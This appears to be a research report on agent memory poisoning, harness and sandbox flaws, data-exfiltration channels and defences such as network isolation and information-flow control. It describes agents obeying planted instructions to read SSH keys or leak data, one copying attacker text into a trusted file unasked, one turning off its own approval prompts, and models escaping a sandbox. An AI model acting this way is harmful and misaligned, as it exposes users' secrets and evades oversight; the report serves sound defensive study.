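Kaviani and colleagues doubt that local storage suits most people, because personal data outgrows a single device and is lost if the device fails. Their objection about size is weak for short facts, since Bhardwaj's tool stores 10,000 memories in 13.6 megabytes, but stronger for the recordings, emails and documents they have in mind.

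The paper's alternative, Opal, keeps the encrypted store on a server and decrypts entries only inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that the server's operator cannot look into. The model runs in an enclave too. Encryption alone would not hide what a question is about, because the operator could see which records it fetches, and those are usually about the same subject. Opal therefore fetches a fixed number of encrypted blocks each time, in a pattern that does not depend on the question. It answered queries in 2.27 seconds in tests, and according to the paper, a major AI provider is considering the design for a service with millions of users. Opal's guarantee holds only if nobody has broken into the enclave, and the paper lists several kinds of attack that remain possible on current hardware.

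## Which risks remain when the memory is local?

An attacker can poison an agent's memory by getting the agent to read hostile text and save it, wherever the memory is stored. An agent with all its memory on a laptop still opens web pages, emails and other people's code, and its harness lets it write to its memory files. Local storage also adds a risk, because other programs running under the user's account can usually read and change those files. A malicious software package can therefore rewrite the agent's memory without involving the model.

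### What agents do with a poisoned file

Gadgil and colleagues tested agents that keep their memory in local text files. They built a folder for a fictional software engineer, with one area for programming and one for personal finance, and ran Claude Code and Codex in it. They planted an instruction in one of the files by hand, then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as adding a search algorithm to a small code library. The tests therefore measure what an agent does with a poisoned memory, but not how an attacker could poison it.

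They tested three planted instructions. The first, in a file the harness loads automatically, required every new Python file to contain code that reads and prints the user's private SSH key, a secret used to log in to other computers. The second, in a file of programming preferences, called for an old library version with known security flaws. The third, in a file of general behaviour rules, promoted a particular credit card in any answer about money.

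| Model | Agent | Wrote code that reads the key | Installed the unsafe library | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The newer and stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused the plainly malicious instruction but usually followed the one that looked like routine setup. In the one trial where Opus did not install the library, it reported that the version had known flaws.

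These percentages come from only ten trials each. If an attack really worked with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in ten trials would be

(1 − p)^10

This stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%, so a result of 0% does not show that a model is immune. The planted code only printed the key, and an attacker would still need an outbound channel to steal it.

GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction to install the unsafe library as legitimate but did not run the installation, so its 0% does not reflect caution. In one case reported by Gadgil and colleagues, it left the installation to the user and, without being asked, copied the attacker's instruction into AGENTS.md, a more trusted file that Codex loads at the start of every session.

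The researchers also ran longer sequences, in which the agent did a task that could trigger the attack, then an unrelated task, then another that could trigger it. Haiku wrote the key-reading code in 60% of the first tasks and 100% of the last. By then the project already contained a file with that code, so the code looked like the project's normal style.

Opus never wrote the code, but the planted rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. It treated the credit card rule similarly, telling the user that the rule looked like a prompt injection and offering to delete it, but leaving it in place in nine of ten sequences. Haiku deleted that rule in four sequences and GPT-5.2 in five. Both Codex models usually deleted the SSH rule, and in the examples Gadgil and colleagues give, the models replaced it with their own rule against exposing secrets.

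Opus's restraint is defensible, since an agent that deletes whatever it distrusts may delete something the user wanted. But the rule then stays in the folder, and the next model that opens the folder can find it. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who nears a usage limit and switches to a weaker model for the rest of the session.

### Getting the text into the file

Gadgil and colleagues planted the instructions by hand, partly because their early attempts to make agents overwrite their own memory files with outside content did not easily succeed. They give no success rate for these attempts. The result seems hard to reconcile with the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 used a chat assistant's memory tool to store 99.8% of false memories about conversation.

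Much of the gap probably comes from the attack text. The agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked by email also kept their memory in local files. When the agents checked their inboxes on a schedule, GPT-5.4 stored 96.4% of the false memories from emails written by a trained model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 73.2%. Neither stored any from the hand-written emails. An attack from an early exploration was probably closer to the hand-written emails, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues used text that an automated search had improved.

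The task was also harder. A chat assistant's memory tool is meant to save short statements about the user, so adding another is routine. ChatGPT's tool accepts plain text, and Claude's has a command for adding an entry. An agent changing CLAUDE.md has to edit the file that contains its own standing rules, and Gadgil and colleagues suspect that agents treat such files as more privileged. The trained emails mostly avoided this obstacle because they planted facts and preferences, which an agent's memory is meant to store.

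The storage format seems to matter much less. Zhang and colleagues replaced the file memory in OpenClaw and Hermes with a Mem0 database. With GPT-5.4 and scheduled inbox checks, the full attack succeeded in 85.7% of cases on each agent, compared with 87.5% for OpenClaw with its usual files. Gadgil and colleagues' failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that memory files on the user's own disk resist poisoning.

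### From one project to all of them

A harness may load text from many more places than the files its user thinks of as memory. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. Their tool searched each harness's source code to find where the harness loads text from, put a random marker in each of those places, and checked whether the marker appeared in the request to the model. It confirmed 282 sources, between 15 and 41 per harness.

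Of the 282 sources that Li and colleagues call vulnerable, only 68 were memory or instruction files. Another 97 were settings in configuration files, 79 were skills and other add-ons, and 38 came from the agent's surroundings, such as folder names or the messages that programmers attach to code changes. Each source is a way for text to get in, so the total does not mean that they found 282 separate working attacks.

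Each source has a role and a scope. The role determines how much weight the model should give the text when instructions conflict. OpenAI's five roles, in descending order of authority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Web page text normally enters in the tool role, whereas 183 of the 282 sources enter in the system role. The scope determines whether the harness loads the text in one session, in every session on one project, or in all of the user's projects. Of the 282 sources, 74 apply to all projects.

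An attacker benefits when text gains authority or reaches more projects. When the agent copies a sentence from a web page into a project's memory file, the sentence gains authority because the harness loads that file in the user or system role. If the agent copies it into the user's general memory file instead, the sentence also reaches projects unrelated to the page.

Li and colleagues found 1,761 pairs of sources in which text could move from the lower source to the higher one, and tested each pair in two sessions. In the first, they put an instruction in the lower source telling the agent to copy some text into the higher one. They then deleted the original and started a new session with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the text reached the higher source in 1,315 cases (75%), and the agent obeyed it in 1,034 (59%).

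These are not success rates for real attacks. The copied text asked for something harmless, such as adding a tag to the reply, so the models had less reason to refuse than if it had asked them to steal data. Each test also began with the attacker's text already in the lower source. But Li and colleagues used simple automated instructions and consider their total a lower bound on the number of usable paths.

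#### A memory tool outside the sandbox

In one demonstration, a user downloaded a code repository, read the obvious instruction files and found nothing suspicious. The user ran Gemini CLI in a sandbox, which is meant to stop an agent from changing anything outside the project folder. However, Gemini CLI also searches subfolders, and it loaded a hostile instruction file from deep inside the repository.

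That file made the agent call its memory tool and save the attacker's text for all projects. The tool could write to the user's home folder even with the sandbox on. Gemini CLI then reloaded its memory, so the new entry took effect in the same session and would stay in memory for later projects even if the user deleted the repository.

This is a flaw in the harness, since the sandbox restricted the agent's ordinary file edits but made an exception for memory. Such an exception is easy to make by accident, because a memory that covers all projects has to be stored outside any one of them, and a sandbox that blocked all writes outside the current project would break the feature.

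#### When the model spots the attack

In another demonstration, the model recognised the attack but the harness carried it out anyway, so a model better at detecting attacks would not have prevented it. Cline, another coding agent, finds the model's commands by looking for certain tags in its reply. The user asked Cline to check a bug report and print any prompt injection it contained instead of following it. The model did so, but Cline treated the printed text as a command and wrote the attacker's instructions into a file that it loads at the start of each session. It also changed its own settings so that later actions would not need the user's approval.

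A project's files can also come from someone other than its owner. In a test on Codex, a contributor's proposed code change included an extra instruction file, which Codex loads in place of the project's normal one. Codex, working as an automatic reviewer, approved a change that contained a serious security hole. When Li and colleagues removed the extra file, Codex reported the hole. According to Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files*, Claude Code has a related weakness. Its project settings are an ordinary file in the repository, so anyone who can commit code can change them.

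Li and colleagues reported their findings to all 12 vendors or maintainers. Versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released since then mitigate the threats, and the measurements above are for earlier versions. The researchers also want vendors to publish a list of everything a harness loads, so that users would at least know where to look.

### Do smaller models resist injection less well?

A user who wants no provider to see the agent's context has to run the model locally, which usually means using a smaller model. If smaller models follow hostile instructions more readily, this user gives up some protection against poisoning in return for privacy. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and most of it comes from models too large to run on an ordinary laptop.

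Simple attacks seem to work better on cheaper models. Zhang and colleagues tested two models with downloadable weights, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. When agents checked their inboxes on a schedule, the simplest hand-written email planted a false memory in MiniMax in 25% of cases and in DeepSeek in 9%, but never in GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. However, a hosted model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had the worst result, storing the false memory in 88% of cases.

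The trained emails removed most of these differences. MiniMax stored 95% of the false memories and DeepSeek 96%, about the same as GPT-5.4. Only Sonnet 4.6, at 73%, did clearly better. A stronger model therefore helped a lot against a crude attack but much less against the trained emails.

Among models from the same company, the larger or stronger one was also not consistently more resistant. Averaged over the three planted instructions, Gadgil and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 63% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 30% on the larger Opus 4.7. OpenAI's stronger model was more vulnerable, with 60% on GPT-5.5 and 23% on GPT-5.2. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the copied text in 58% of cases, almost the same as GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro each obeyed it in 65 of 102 cases in Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, however, GPT-5.4 mini obeyed it in 49 of 51 cases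 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 31.

An attack sometimes fails because the model is too weak to carry it out. GPT-5.2 never installed the unsafe library, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 mini overlooked some instructions in less prominent parts of its context. Such weakness would be a poor safeguard, since a model that misses the attacker's instructions will probably miss some of the user's too.

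People who run their own model can choose one trained to resist injection. Zhang and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, and it still stored 49% of the false memories from the trained emails. The other models stored more, but without results for the same model before this training, it is unclear how much the training helped.

A downloaded model also comes without the classifiers that companies such as Google and Microsoft run around their hosted assistants. An attacker can practise attacks on the same weights, as Tian and colleagues did with a small Qwen2.5 model. Someone who moves to a small local model will probably have less protection, especially from crude attacks, which are the easiest to send.

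### Packages and skills that rewrite memory

A program running under the user's account can edit the agent's memory files directly, so the model's resistance to injection doesn't protect them. Cisco researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of them, calls the method MemoryTrap.

In the demonstration, the user asked Claude Code to set up a code repository. Claude offered to install the required packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript software, and the user agreed. An npm package can run a script while it installs, and this one overwrote the memory file of every project on the computer. The script also changed Claude Code's global settings so that the attacker's text entered the context with every message, and it turned automatic memory back on if the user had turned it off.

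Cisco then asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, a secret that gives a program access to an online service. The agent recommended putting it directly in the project's shared code and gave no warning.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing users' memories from the system prompt, which gives a planted entry less authority. A script can still write to the memory files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any scripts that run under that account, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

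That position is defensible, because a malicious script with the user's permissions could steal passwords without touching the agent. But a poisoned memory lets the attacker keep influencing the agent after the user has removed the package. The memory is ordinary sentences in a notes file, so a scanner built to find malicious code may well ignore it.

Attackers can also reach an agent through skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that users install to teach the agent new tasks. A skill runs with the agent's permissions. In February 2026 the security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from two public collections, and its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads designed to steal passwords, install backdoors or send data out. Eight of the malicious skills were still available when Snyk published its results. The headline's figure of 1,467 "malicious payloads"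 is misleading because it includes every skill with a security flaw, even flaws caused by carelessness.

A malicious skill can change an agent's memory files, so Snyk advises users to check them, but it does not count how many skills did so. A user can also poison the memory by accident. Gadgil and colleagues point out that people often share instruction files online, and anyone who copies one adopts every line in it.

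### Malware that steals the memory

Malware can also copy the memory and send it to a thief. Infostealers are programs that steal passwords and other valuable files. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks them, found one that had taken the whole OpenClaw folder from a victim's machine. Paganini (2026) reported the case on 17 February in *Hackers steal OpenClaw configuration in emerging AI agent threat*.

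The malware searched for certain file types and folder names, and OpenClaw's folder matched. It had no special feature for AI agents. The stolen files included the agent's memory, a private key that identified the device, and an access token. A thief could use the token to connect to the agent remotely if the victim's computer accepted remote connections.

Hudson Rock infers from how the agent works that the memory files probably held daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. This single infection shows that such theft happens, but not how common it is. The company expects malware makers to add features aimed at agents, as they already have for Chrome and Telegram.

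Hosted memory has a similar weakness, because malware that steals a browser's login session may be able to open the user's account and read the memory there. But the user can end the thief's access by logging out all devices, whereas a thief who has copied a local memory folder keeps the copy.

### Windows Recall and the limits of encryption

Microsoft met the same problem with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen and makes them searchable. Recall keeps a detailed record of a person's life on their own computer, though it is not an agent. According to Voss, it was on by default and stored most of its data unencrypted when Microsoft announced it in May 2024. Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database* recounts that the security researcher Alexander Hagenah wrote a tool, TotalRecall, that made the data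 trivially easy to copy. Microsoft withdrew the feature in June 2024 and released a redesigned version in April 2025.

Microsoft acknowledged in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) that moving AI data onto the PC creates its own security challenges. The new version of Recall stays off until the user turns it on. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Details How it Made Windows 11’s Recall Feature More Secure*, it encrypts the saved screenshots, and a security chip protects the keys, which work only inside an enclave. To open the store, the user has to confirm their identity through Windows Hello with a face, fingerprint or PIN.

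This design protects the data from someone who steals the laptop and from other people with accounts on it, but it protects less against malware running as the user. In March 2026 Hagenah reported a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, that gets the data without breaking the encryption. Once the user has unlocked Recall, Windows passes the decrypted data to an ordinary program outside the enclave, and the tool collects it there. The tool needs no administrator rights, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

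The tool can wait for the user to unlock Recall or trigger the unlock request itself. Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions* reports that some actions, including copying the most recent pictures and deleting the whole database, don't require unlocking. Microsoft decided on 3 April that this was not a vulnerability. It argued that the harm is reduced because access expires after a time and Recall limits repeated queries. A full fix would probably mean rebuilding basic parts of Windows, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

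An agent's memory is harder to protect with a fingerprint check. Recall can require one because the user is at the computer when they search it. An agent that checks the inbox every hour has to read its memory while the user is away, so the key must be available without them, and malware running under the same account may be able to use it too. Running the agent under a separate account would keep its files away from malware in the user's own account. But it would not have stopped Cisco's attack, in which the agent itself installed the malicious package, because the script would have run under the agent's account, with access to the agent's memory.

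## What does cutting off the network add, and where does it fail?

Network isolation removes the network routes an attacker could use to extract the contents of an agent's memory. An agent with no outbound channel cannot leak anything over the network, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions in a poisoned memory. Partial isolation protects less, because the attacker may be able to collect data through any site the agent can still reach. Isolation does not remove the poisoned memory, which can still distort the agent's work and cause a leak once the machine is back online.

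The main advantage of blocking routes is that the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), prompt injections in one benchmark worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt the attack over 100 attempts. Those rates are low, but an attack planted in memory could work in any session that loads it, so the risk accumulates.

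Model-level defences also do badly when an instruction seems to come from the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send cloud login keys to an outside server. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences are meant to catch instructions that conflict with the user's wishes, and here the user had supplied the instruction. A planted memory that reads like one of the user's habits could be just as hard to recognise. A firewall that blocks the outside server would stop the transfer in either case.

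### Four degrees of isolation

| Degree | What the agent can reach | What could still carry data out |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Only its own machine | Nothing, until someone reconnects the machine or copies its files |
| Cached pages, read-only | Copies of web pages that the provider has already saved | Nothing reaches the websites, though the provider sees what the agent asks for |
| Approved list with an inspecting proxy | Approved sites, if each request also passes a check | Any request that the check wrongly allows |
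| Approved list alone | Every function of every approved site | Any approved site where an attacker can read what the agent sends |

A proxy is a program that all of the agent's traffic has to pass through. A simple proxy checks only the site's name against the approved list. An inspecting proxy also decrypts the request and checks its contents, for example to see whose account it uses.

Cached pages stop a leak because the agent reads a saved copy and the website never receives a request. But the copy has the same text as the original, so it can still plant a memory.

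An agent that uses a hosted model must stay connected to the model's provider. When the agent's maker says that network access is off, this usually means that the commands the agent runs can't reach the network.

### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the user turns it on, the operating system restricts which files and sites the agent's shell commands can reach. The list of approved sites starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs a site that isn't on it. However, Anthropic says the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the page-fetching tool may still be able to reach a site that isn't on the sandbox's list. Claude may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, unless the user has disabled that option.

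Asking the user for permission is a weak safeguard. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests added up. The sandbox reduced requests by 84%, since most commands could run inside it without approval. For unattended work, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files), which also restricts tools the built-in sandbox doesn't cover.

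Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands have no network access unless the user enables it, and that web search returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. Enabling network access lets commands reach any site unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that restricts them to certain sites.

In the hosted version of Codex, a setup script first downloads the software the task needs, with full internet access and any passwords it requires. The harness then removes the passwords and, by default, cuts the connection before the agent starts. This suits programming, where people can often predict what a task will need. OpenAI uses a looser policy for its own staff. Codex can reach expected sites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and it can search only cached pages.

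### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced a similar option for ChatGPT in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits browsing to cached pages, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, and turns off Deep Research and agent mode. On personal accounts, it also stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or changing anything in them where this would conflict with the setting's protections. OpenAI says that no live browsing requests leave its controlled network.

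Lockdown Mode's restrictions would probably have closed the outbound channels in SpAIware, HackedGPT and ZombieAgent, which all needed ChatGPT to load an image or a page from outside. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the feature "looks really good to me". It removes the tools an attacker would use, unlike the detection products he distrusts.

Lockdown Mode does not change how ChatGPT saves or loads memories, and users can still upload files that might plant new ones. A user can also turn the mode off for a single chat. If that chat loads a planted memory, it again combines the attacker's instruction, private data and a live connection. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises them to avoid apps that can write data where an attacker might see it.

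### Approved sites that accept data

An approved list limits where data can go, but an attacker may be able to collect the data from an approved site. The attack on Anthropic's file service, mentioned earlier, worked this way. In October 2025, Claude's hosted code tool could reach only a short list of sites, mostly sources of software packages. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* points out that the list also included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads.

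In Rehberger's demonstration, a hostile document made Claude retrieve the user's last conversation through its memory feature and save it to a file. Claude then used a key from the document to upload the file to the attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then said on 30 October that it should not have done so.

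In January 2026, PromptArmor used the same route to take confidential files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine with restricted network access. Anthropic says of this kind of attack that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The proxy checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files.

Anthropic fixed the leak in Cowork with an inspecting proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Rehberger had suggested much the same remedy, letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic now thinks of each approved site as permission to use everything that site can do.

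Other companies have had the same problem. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes several examples:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browser to approved sites, but the default list included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests.
- The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, so an attacker could collect private emails in a form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed it.
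- Salesforce's agent trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data. Salesforce then corrected its list and added a stricter check on links.

Sites where anyone can publish are especially risky. Until version 2.1.163, Claude Code's page-fetching tool approved every page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, including pages an attacker had made, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*. Some trusted sites also redirect visitors elsewhere, and OpenAI warns that checking only the first address can miss the real destination.

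An agent limited to requests that normally just read a page can still leak data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes this option for the hosted version of Codex, and it would block an ordinary file upload. But a read request can carry data in its web address, which is how the emails from Superhuman reached the attacker's form. Codex also offers a ready-made list of 71 domains for programmers, including GitHub, which Anthropic cites as a domain broad enough to create a leak.

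### Leaks through name lookups

An agent can leak data through the domain name system (DNS) even when a firewall blocks its connections to websites. Before connecting to a site, a computer uses DNS to find the site's numerical address, and DNS passes the request to a server responsible for that site's name. An attacker can own a domain and run the server that answers for it. If an agent looks up a name under that domain that contains private data, the attacker's server receives the data as part of the request.

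Claude Code had this weakness in 2025. It normally asked before running a command, but it ran those on a list of safe commands without approval, and a few of these could look up domain names. Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* how text in a file could make the agent read a secret key and send it out in a lookup. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4, by 6 June. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands.

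Claude's hosted sandbox had a related fault. It blocked web traffic correctly but let name lookups through first, according to Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox*. Zenity reported this on 28 November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had closed the channel. By May 2026, a newer deployment had reopened it. A company therefore needs to repeat its isolation tests after each update.

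The reliable fix is to check a domain name before looking it up. Claude Code's current sandbox gives commands no direct route to the network, and its proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the approved list. Anthropic acknowledges that some programs can still disguise their real destination, because the proxy relies on the site name the program supplies and doesn't normally decrypt traffic. Users who need stronger protection can install their own proxy that inspects traffic.

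### Protection that covers only some of the product

SpAIware was possible because some of OpenAI's own apps lacked its check on links. Embrace The Red says the same could happen with the newer check, because a developer who doesn't know about a protection won't add it to a new feature. Lockdown Mode has a similar gap by design, as it doesn't affect network access in Codex. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Codex could easily assume it covers both.

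Network settings may also fail to restrict traffic as intended. SecurityWeek reports that a Claude Code setting meant to block all outgoing traffic once allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025 and later patched a second flaw that could let traffic reach a site outside the approved list.

*Beyond permission prompts*, the Anthropic post that introduced the sandbox, claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". These flaws undercut that claim. Anthropic's more cautious 2026 account says that the long-established parts of its sandboxes held up and that the failures came in the parts it had built itself, such as the proxy that enforced the approved list.

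### How small a channel is enough

A narrow outbound channel may seem harmless, but passwords and card numbers contain very little information. Suppose an agent can make N different requests that the attacker can tell apart, such as visits to N pages on the attacker's site. Each request then carries log₂ N bits of information. A secret of L characters, each chosen at random from A possibilities, contains L × log₂ A bits. The number of requests needed to send it is

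L × log₂ A / log₂ N

rounded up. The table gives the result for a 16-digit card number and for a random 12-character password that may use any of the 95 characters on a standard keyboard.

| Different requests available | Card number (53 bits) | Password (79 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 requests | 79 requests |
| 36 | 11 requests | 16 requests |
| 1,000 | 6 requests | 8 requests |

Embrace The Red notes that many websites already have 36 pages in a search index, enough for one page per letter and digit. An agent comparing hotels might open 16 pages in an ordinary session, so a limit on the amount of traffic would neither prevent nor reveal this theft. Name lookups are even faster, because a domain name can be up to 253 characters long, enough to fit either secret in a single lookup.

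A narrow channel makes it harder to steal a large memory store. Sending a 13.6-megabyte store like Bhardwaj's would take about 21 million requests if each request could only select one of 36 pages, whereas Anthropic's file service could have received it in one upload. An attacker who wants a single password, however, needs only a few requests.

Rehberger suggests two ways to make these leaks harder. A provider could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit sends no new request, or it could stop the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. He acknowledges that small amounts of data could still get out.

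### Harms that need no network

An agent cut off from the network can still give bad advice. The planted rule that made GPT-5.5 recommend a particular credit card, for example, needed no outbound channel, because the attacker profits when the victim acts on the advice. OpenAI says that even in Lockdown Mode, hidden instructions in an uploaded file could lead ChatGPT to give an incorrect answer.

The agent can also damage any file it is allowed to change. Cowork's virtual machine can access the folder the user has chosen and little else, but Anthropic accepts that a compromised agent could do harm inside that folder. Users can make the folder read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them. For code, OpenAI recommends saving versions often so the user can undo changes. This works only if somebody notices the damage, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet could go unnoticed for months.

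Insecure code falls between immediate damage and a later leak. An offline agent cannot download an unsafe library, but it can add the library to a project's list of required software. A colleague who later builds the project on a connected machine will install the library.

All of this depends on the agent staying inside its sandbox, but Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its own models had escaped one to complete a task.

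### Leaks after the machine reconnects

A stored instruction can remain in memory after the network is restored. Suppose an agent works offline for a month and reads a hostile document that someone copied onto the laptop. It stores an instruction to send out the user's passwords, tries to follow it and fails because it has no connection. When the user connects the laptop to install updates, the harness loads the same memory, and this time the attempt may succeed. By then the agent may also have recorded a month of private work.

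An isolated session can also affect later ones in other ways. Anthropic warns that if an agent inside a sandbox can write to Claude Code's configuration files, it can leave commands that run outside the sandbox the next time the program starts. The built-in sandbox stops shell commands from changing most of these files. Anthropic's list of protected files does not include a project's CLAUDE.md, so a command could presumably still leave an instruction there.

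A person can carry private data off an offline machine without realizing it. An offline agent might write a report that links to an image on an attacker's server, with private text in the image's address. The image can't load on the isolated machine, but if the user emails the report to a colleague, the colleague's computer may request the image and send the text to the attacker. The flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork was similar: the data left when the user opened a message the agent had written. Plain text is safer to transfer than a document that loads images or runs code.

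Isolation therefore has to last as long as the memory does. A user who wants to reconnect an agent could keep separate memory stores for offline and online work, or start again with an empty store. Anthropic expects checks on stored content at the start of a session will need to become more common.

### The cost of losing the web

An agent without web access cannot book a flight or check today's price, and cached pages only partly help because they may be out of date. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off significant, and OpenAI says the mode isn't intended for everyone. Full isolation makes most sense for work that needs little from outside, such as searching private notes or editing an existing program, but it would remove many of the reasons to have a personal assistant.

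Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which blocked the software's access. Administrators can export a record of events afterwards, but Anthropic says this is not the same as live monitoring.

Willison lists three conditions for data theft and considers the third, a way to send data out, generally the easiest to remove. This is true for a coding agent that can download its software in advance, but less so for an assistant whose job is to send emails and make bookings.

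### One agent to browse, another to remember

Another option is to split the work between two agents. One reads the web but has no access to memory or private data. The other has the memory but no direct access to the web, and requests information from the first. Hostile text on a page then reaches only the first agent, which holds no data worth stealing.

When one agent browses and another holds the memory, the weak point is what passes between them. OpenAI separated SearchGPT from ChatGPT's memory this way, but SearchGPT returned ordinary text, and Tenable used its summaries to pass instructions to ChatGPT. Anthropic suggests that the browsing agent return structured facts instead. For a hotel search, the harness could accept only a name, a price and a date, with the price as a number. That leaves little room for an instruction, though a page could still supply a false price. Anthropic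 also warns developers not to trust the browsing agent's output more than the page it came from just because their own software produced it.

Data can also leak in the other direction. If a planted memory makes the second agent include a diagnosis in its search request, the browsing agent will send it to the web. The harness therefore has to restrict the requests too, for instance to a city and a range of dates. This works well for predictable tasks like hotel searches but is much harder for open-ended research, where neither the question nor the answer fits a fixed format.

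## Which rules on writing and using memory stop the attack, and at what cost?

A harness can enforce rules that prevent planted memories from being used to steal private data, but each rule also stops the agent from doing something useful. The strictest is information-flow control, which labels data by its origin and blocks actions that the labels forbid. In tests on an email assistant, it prevented every theft, but the assistant could no longer answer an email it had just read. Defences that rely on the model's or the user's judgement restrict the agent less but fail more often.

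### One hostile email, 100 harmless sessions

Das and colleagues compared four such rules in *Trojan Hippo* (2026). They built a simulated assistant that could read and search an inbox and send, reply to or forward emails. The attacker could only email the user, but knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design. The hostile email planted an instruction to send the attacker whatever the user wrote about a chosen sensitive subject.

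An automated search improved the email on a practice case. The researchers then tested it on 20 new cases, four each about finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. Each success rate is therefore out of 20, so 5% is one case.

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack did not steadily weaken when the user held up to 100 harmless sessions between the hostile email and the sensitive message. Yang and colleagues saw a large drop after about 50 sessions. Das and colleagues probably did not see one because they always ended their tests on the attacker's subject.

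These rates are rough. When the researchers shuffled the 100 harmless sessions, the assistant that kept its full history leaked in every case under 14 of 20 orderings and far less often under the other six. In the published example, the user also asks the assistant to print the unread emails word for word, which puts the attacker's text into the assistant's reply and then into memory. A user who asked for a summary might be harder to attack.

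Das and colleagues also tried the emails tuned for GPT-5-mini, the second model, on the larger GPT-5 without adapting them. The emails worked in 70% of cases with similarity search, 35% with full history, 5% with a saved list and none with Mem0.

### Four rules

Each rule interferes with one step of the attack: storage, retrieval or sending.

- **User's words only** (storage). The harness saves what the user typed and discards the assistant's replies and the output of its tools. Das and colleagues could not apply this to a saved list, because there the model itself writes the entries and did not reliably keep to the rule.
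- **No saving after outside content** (storage). Once the assistant has opened the inbox, the harness saves nothing more in that session.
- **Short entries** (retrieval). The harness cuts entries to 80 characters, so that the subject that triggers the attack and the instruction to send data may end up in separate pieces.
- **Information-flow control** (sending). The harness may save and retrieve anything, but it blocks outgoing email in any session that outside content could have influenced.

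The table gives the attack success rate after 100 harmless sessions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5-mini second.

| Rule | Saved list | Mem0 | Similarity search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| User's words only | n/a | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| No saving after outside content | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Short entries | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | n/a |
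| Information-flow control | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

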